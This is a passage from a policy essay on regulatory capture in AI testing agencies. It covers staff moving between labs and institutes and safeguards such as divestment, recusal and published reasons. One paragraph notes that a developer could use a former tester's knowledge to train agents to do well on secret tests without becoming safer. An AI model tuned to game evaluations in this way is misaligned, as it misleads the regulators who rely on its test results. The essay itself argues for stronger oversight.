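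An early account of the research, UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, describes 104 people who left PCAOB inspection jobs for senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms. A firm with 16 deficiencies in an inspection report hired about one more former inspector over the next 18 months than a firm with nine. The hiring seemed to help, since firms that hired more former inspectors had fewer deficiencies in later reports. The improvement came a year after the hire, which suggests that the former inspectors were retraining colleagues and not just passing on secrets. Hiring people from the body that sets accounting standards, who knew accounting but not the inspections, had no such effect.

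In the published paper, however, Hendricks and colleagues found no significant link between the number of hires and the quality of the audits. The former inspectors apparently knew how to carry out and document an audit to satisfy an inspector, which does not necessarily make a company's accounts more accurate. Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*, so the effect on audit quality remains in dispute.

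Some former inspectors did pass on secrets. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that former officials of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) disclosed which audits by the accounting firm KPMG the board planned to inspect. KPMG partners could then revise the paperwork for those audits before the inspections. The firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

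An AI tester who joins a developer could do similar damage without taking any documents. The tester knows what the secret tasks look like, which signs of misbehaviour the agency searches for, and how many transcripts anyone reads. The developer could use this knowledge to make its agents safer, or to train them to do well on that kind of test, and the agency would see better scores either way. Unlike a financial regulator, though, an AI regulator can replace many of its secrets. It could retire the tests a departing tester worked on, which it would soon have to do anyway as models improve.

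### What is known about AI

There is little direct evidence about capture in AI. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers pay attention to, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the companies' status, which is one of Kwak's three mechanisms, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The movement of staff was not among the six channels mentioned most often.

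Wei and colleagues interviewed experts when the first AI safety institutes were new and had few former employees, so the experts had little evidence to draw on. The experts were also reporting impressions, so a channel of influence that many of them mentioned may be the easiest to notice rather than the most powerful.

People have since moved in both directions between AI companies and government institutes. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to UK AISI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, went to Anthropic. These moves do not show that anyone was lenient. No study yet seems to compare how testers treated the companies they later joined with how they treated others.

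Such a study may not be possible for a long time, because there are too few decisions. Suppose an agency does 50 evaluations a year, half of them led by testers who later join a developer, and about half of all evaluations end in serious criticism. After one year, the two groups' rates of criticism would have to differ by about 28 percentage points to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level. The bias among patent examiners was around ten points. To have even a 50% chance of detecting a bias of that size, the agency would need nearly 400 evaluations, which would take about eight years, so an AI regulator can't wait for statistical proof of capture before it adopts safeguards.

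### Two officials with ties to Anthropic

Two governments have dealt very differently with officials who had links to the same company.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became head of the British taskforce that turned into UK AISI in 2023. He owned shares in Anthropic, whose models the new body would test. He sold them after taking the job and went on to chair the institute. The sale removed most of the conflict because it was financial, but Hogarth kept his knowledge of the industry and presumably his friendships there.

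In April 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the American testing centre, then called CAISI. He left after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the administration asked Burns to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

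The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). It said Burns was still going through the hiring process when it selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department disputed how far the appointment had got, but its account does not explain why it changed its mind.

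Concern about a conflict of interest would have been reasonable, because Burns would have overseen tests of his recent employer's models. But the usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about that employer, or to resolve the conflict before the appointment. The reports also mention only Anthropic as the problem, although Burns had worked for OpenAI too. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. On the public evidence, politics explains the removal better than a conflict-of-interest rule does, but the White House's reasons are known only second-hand.

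Engineers considering a government job may also learn from Hogarth's case that they may have to sell shares, and from Burns's that they may lose the job within a week because of something on their CV that the government could have read beforehand.

### Safeguards and what they cost

**Divestment**, or selling shares in the companies an agency oversees, deals with the clearest conflict of interest. If an official owned £2 million of shares in a developer, a report that moved the price by 5% would change the official's wealth by £100,000, more than two thirds of the top ordinary salary at UK AISI. None of the studies above measured what divestment achieves, but sums this large make a strong case for it even without one. Divestment can be expensive for recruits, who may have to sell early in a company's growth or may hold shares that are difficult to sell at all. An agency could ease this by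 allowing a few months for the sale and keeping the recruit away from that company's products until it is complete.

Recusal means an official takes no part in decisions about a particular company. It burdens recruits very little, but the agency loses the person who knows the company best. If an agency has nine testers, three from each of three developers, six remain available for each company. In a team of three, with one from each developer, only two remain, and they may lack the necessary skill. An agency could let the recused tester explain how the company's systems work while somebody else judges the results.

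Recusal rules also need to cover future employers, which is harder. The patent examiners favoured firms that might have hired them as well as the one that did, so a rule that applied only after a job offer would miss much of this favouritism. Lucca and colleagues cite older research on American communications commissioners, which found that those who later joined the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office. Officials should probably have to tell their agency when they start looking for a job, and stop judging possible employers from that point. METR took a milder precaution at Anthropic, where a colleague reviewed the work of a team member who had turned down a job with the company.

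Cooling-off periods limit what people may do for some time after they leave a regulator, but they have drawbacks. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could not appear before it for clients of his new law firm for a year, though POGO points out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A complete ban on working for the industry would close this gap, but Tabakovic and Wollmann, deHaan and colleagues, and von Knebel all warn that it would deter many of the best applicants.

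Banking regulators already struggle to keep educated staff. Half of all stays lasted six years or less, and staff with a graduate degree stayed about two years less than others. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports researchers' warning that limits on movement could make this worse. A long ban on industry jobs would especially harm people who test AI agents, because much of their skill would be out of date by the time it ended. Narrower limits seem better. An agency could let former staff take industry jobs but forbid them to work on any case they handled, use its confidential tests or lobby former colleagues.

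Higher pay is the only safeguard that directly helps recruitment. It should also make officials less eager to please a future employer, although none of these studies tested this by raising officials' pay. No government will match the multimillion-dollar packages at the top AI companies. A more realistic aim is to pay officials enough that they can afford to stay for several years, which would also mean fewer of them are looking for their next job at any one time.

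An agency can publish the reasons for its decisions without putting off recruits. Von Knebel gives the example of Peru's communications and energy regulators, which publish a table of the comments they received on a proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. An AI regulator could do the same when it decides that a developer's tests are good enough. Publishing reasons helps against all three routes to capture, because competitors, academics and journalists can object to a weak argument whichever route produced it. It helps less when the reasons depend on confidential evidence, as many did in METR's work at Anthropic. Outsiders can then check very little, and the agency needs a second group of officials with access to the file.

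Regulators can also draw on several sources of expertise at little cost, provided no one source dominates. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, according to von Knebel. The group dropped the "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens from its guidelines, and industry representatives welcomed the more positive result. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence for its hearings. An AI regulator could similarly pay outside testers to challenge a developer's claims. It could also recruit from universities, security firms and several developers, so that no company's former staff dominate a team. Having a second reader from a different background check each evaluation and rotating teams between companies would also help.

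Divestment, early recusal and published reasons would be a good start for an agency that could adopt only a few of these measures. Each addresses a known problem, and together they would deter far fewer engineers than a long ban on working in the industry.

### Control by politicians

Most of these safeguards protect officials from companies but do little to protect them from ministers. The two kinds of influence are easy to confuse because both can lead an agency to soften or withhold a finding. Unlike a company, an elected government has a right to influence its agencies. It may decide how much risk the country accepts, set an agency's priorities and choose its leaders, but it should not decide whether a test succeeded.

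The Burns case shows how political control can resemble protection against capture. To distinguish the two, one can ask whether the government applies the same rule to people from every company, whether it announced the rule before making the appointment, and whether staff can still publish findings the government dislikes. Officials who remove a former Anthropic employee to protect independence should also object to a former employee of a company they favour. At the American centre, the pause on publishing and the reported request that staff answer informally to a White House office make it harder to believe that independence was the aim.

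Political control can also help a company. A developer that fails to persuade an agency's testers can take its case to a minister, who understands the evidence less well and may want the company's investment.

Law has to protect against this more than personnel rules do. A legislature could give the head of a testing body a fixed term, require the government to state its reasons for a dismissal, and give the body a right to publish its findings after removing dangerous details. It could also specify which ties to industry disqualify a candidate and which require only selling shares or recusal. Nearly everyone who is good at testing AI agents has worked with an AI company in some way, so without a written rule, politicians can find grounds to remove almost any of them.
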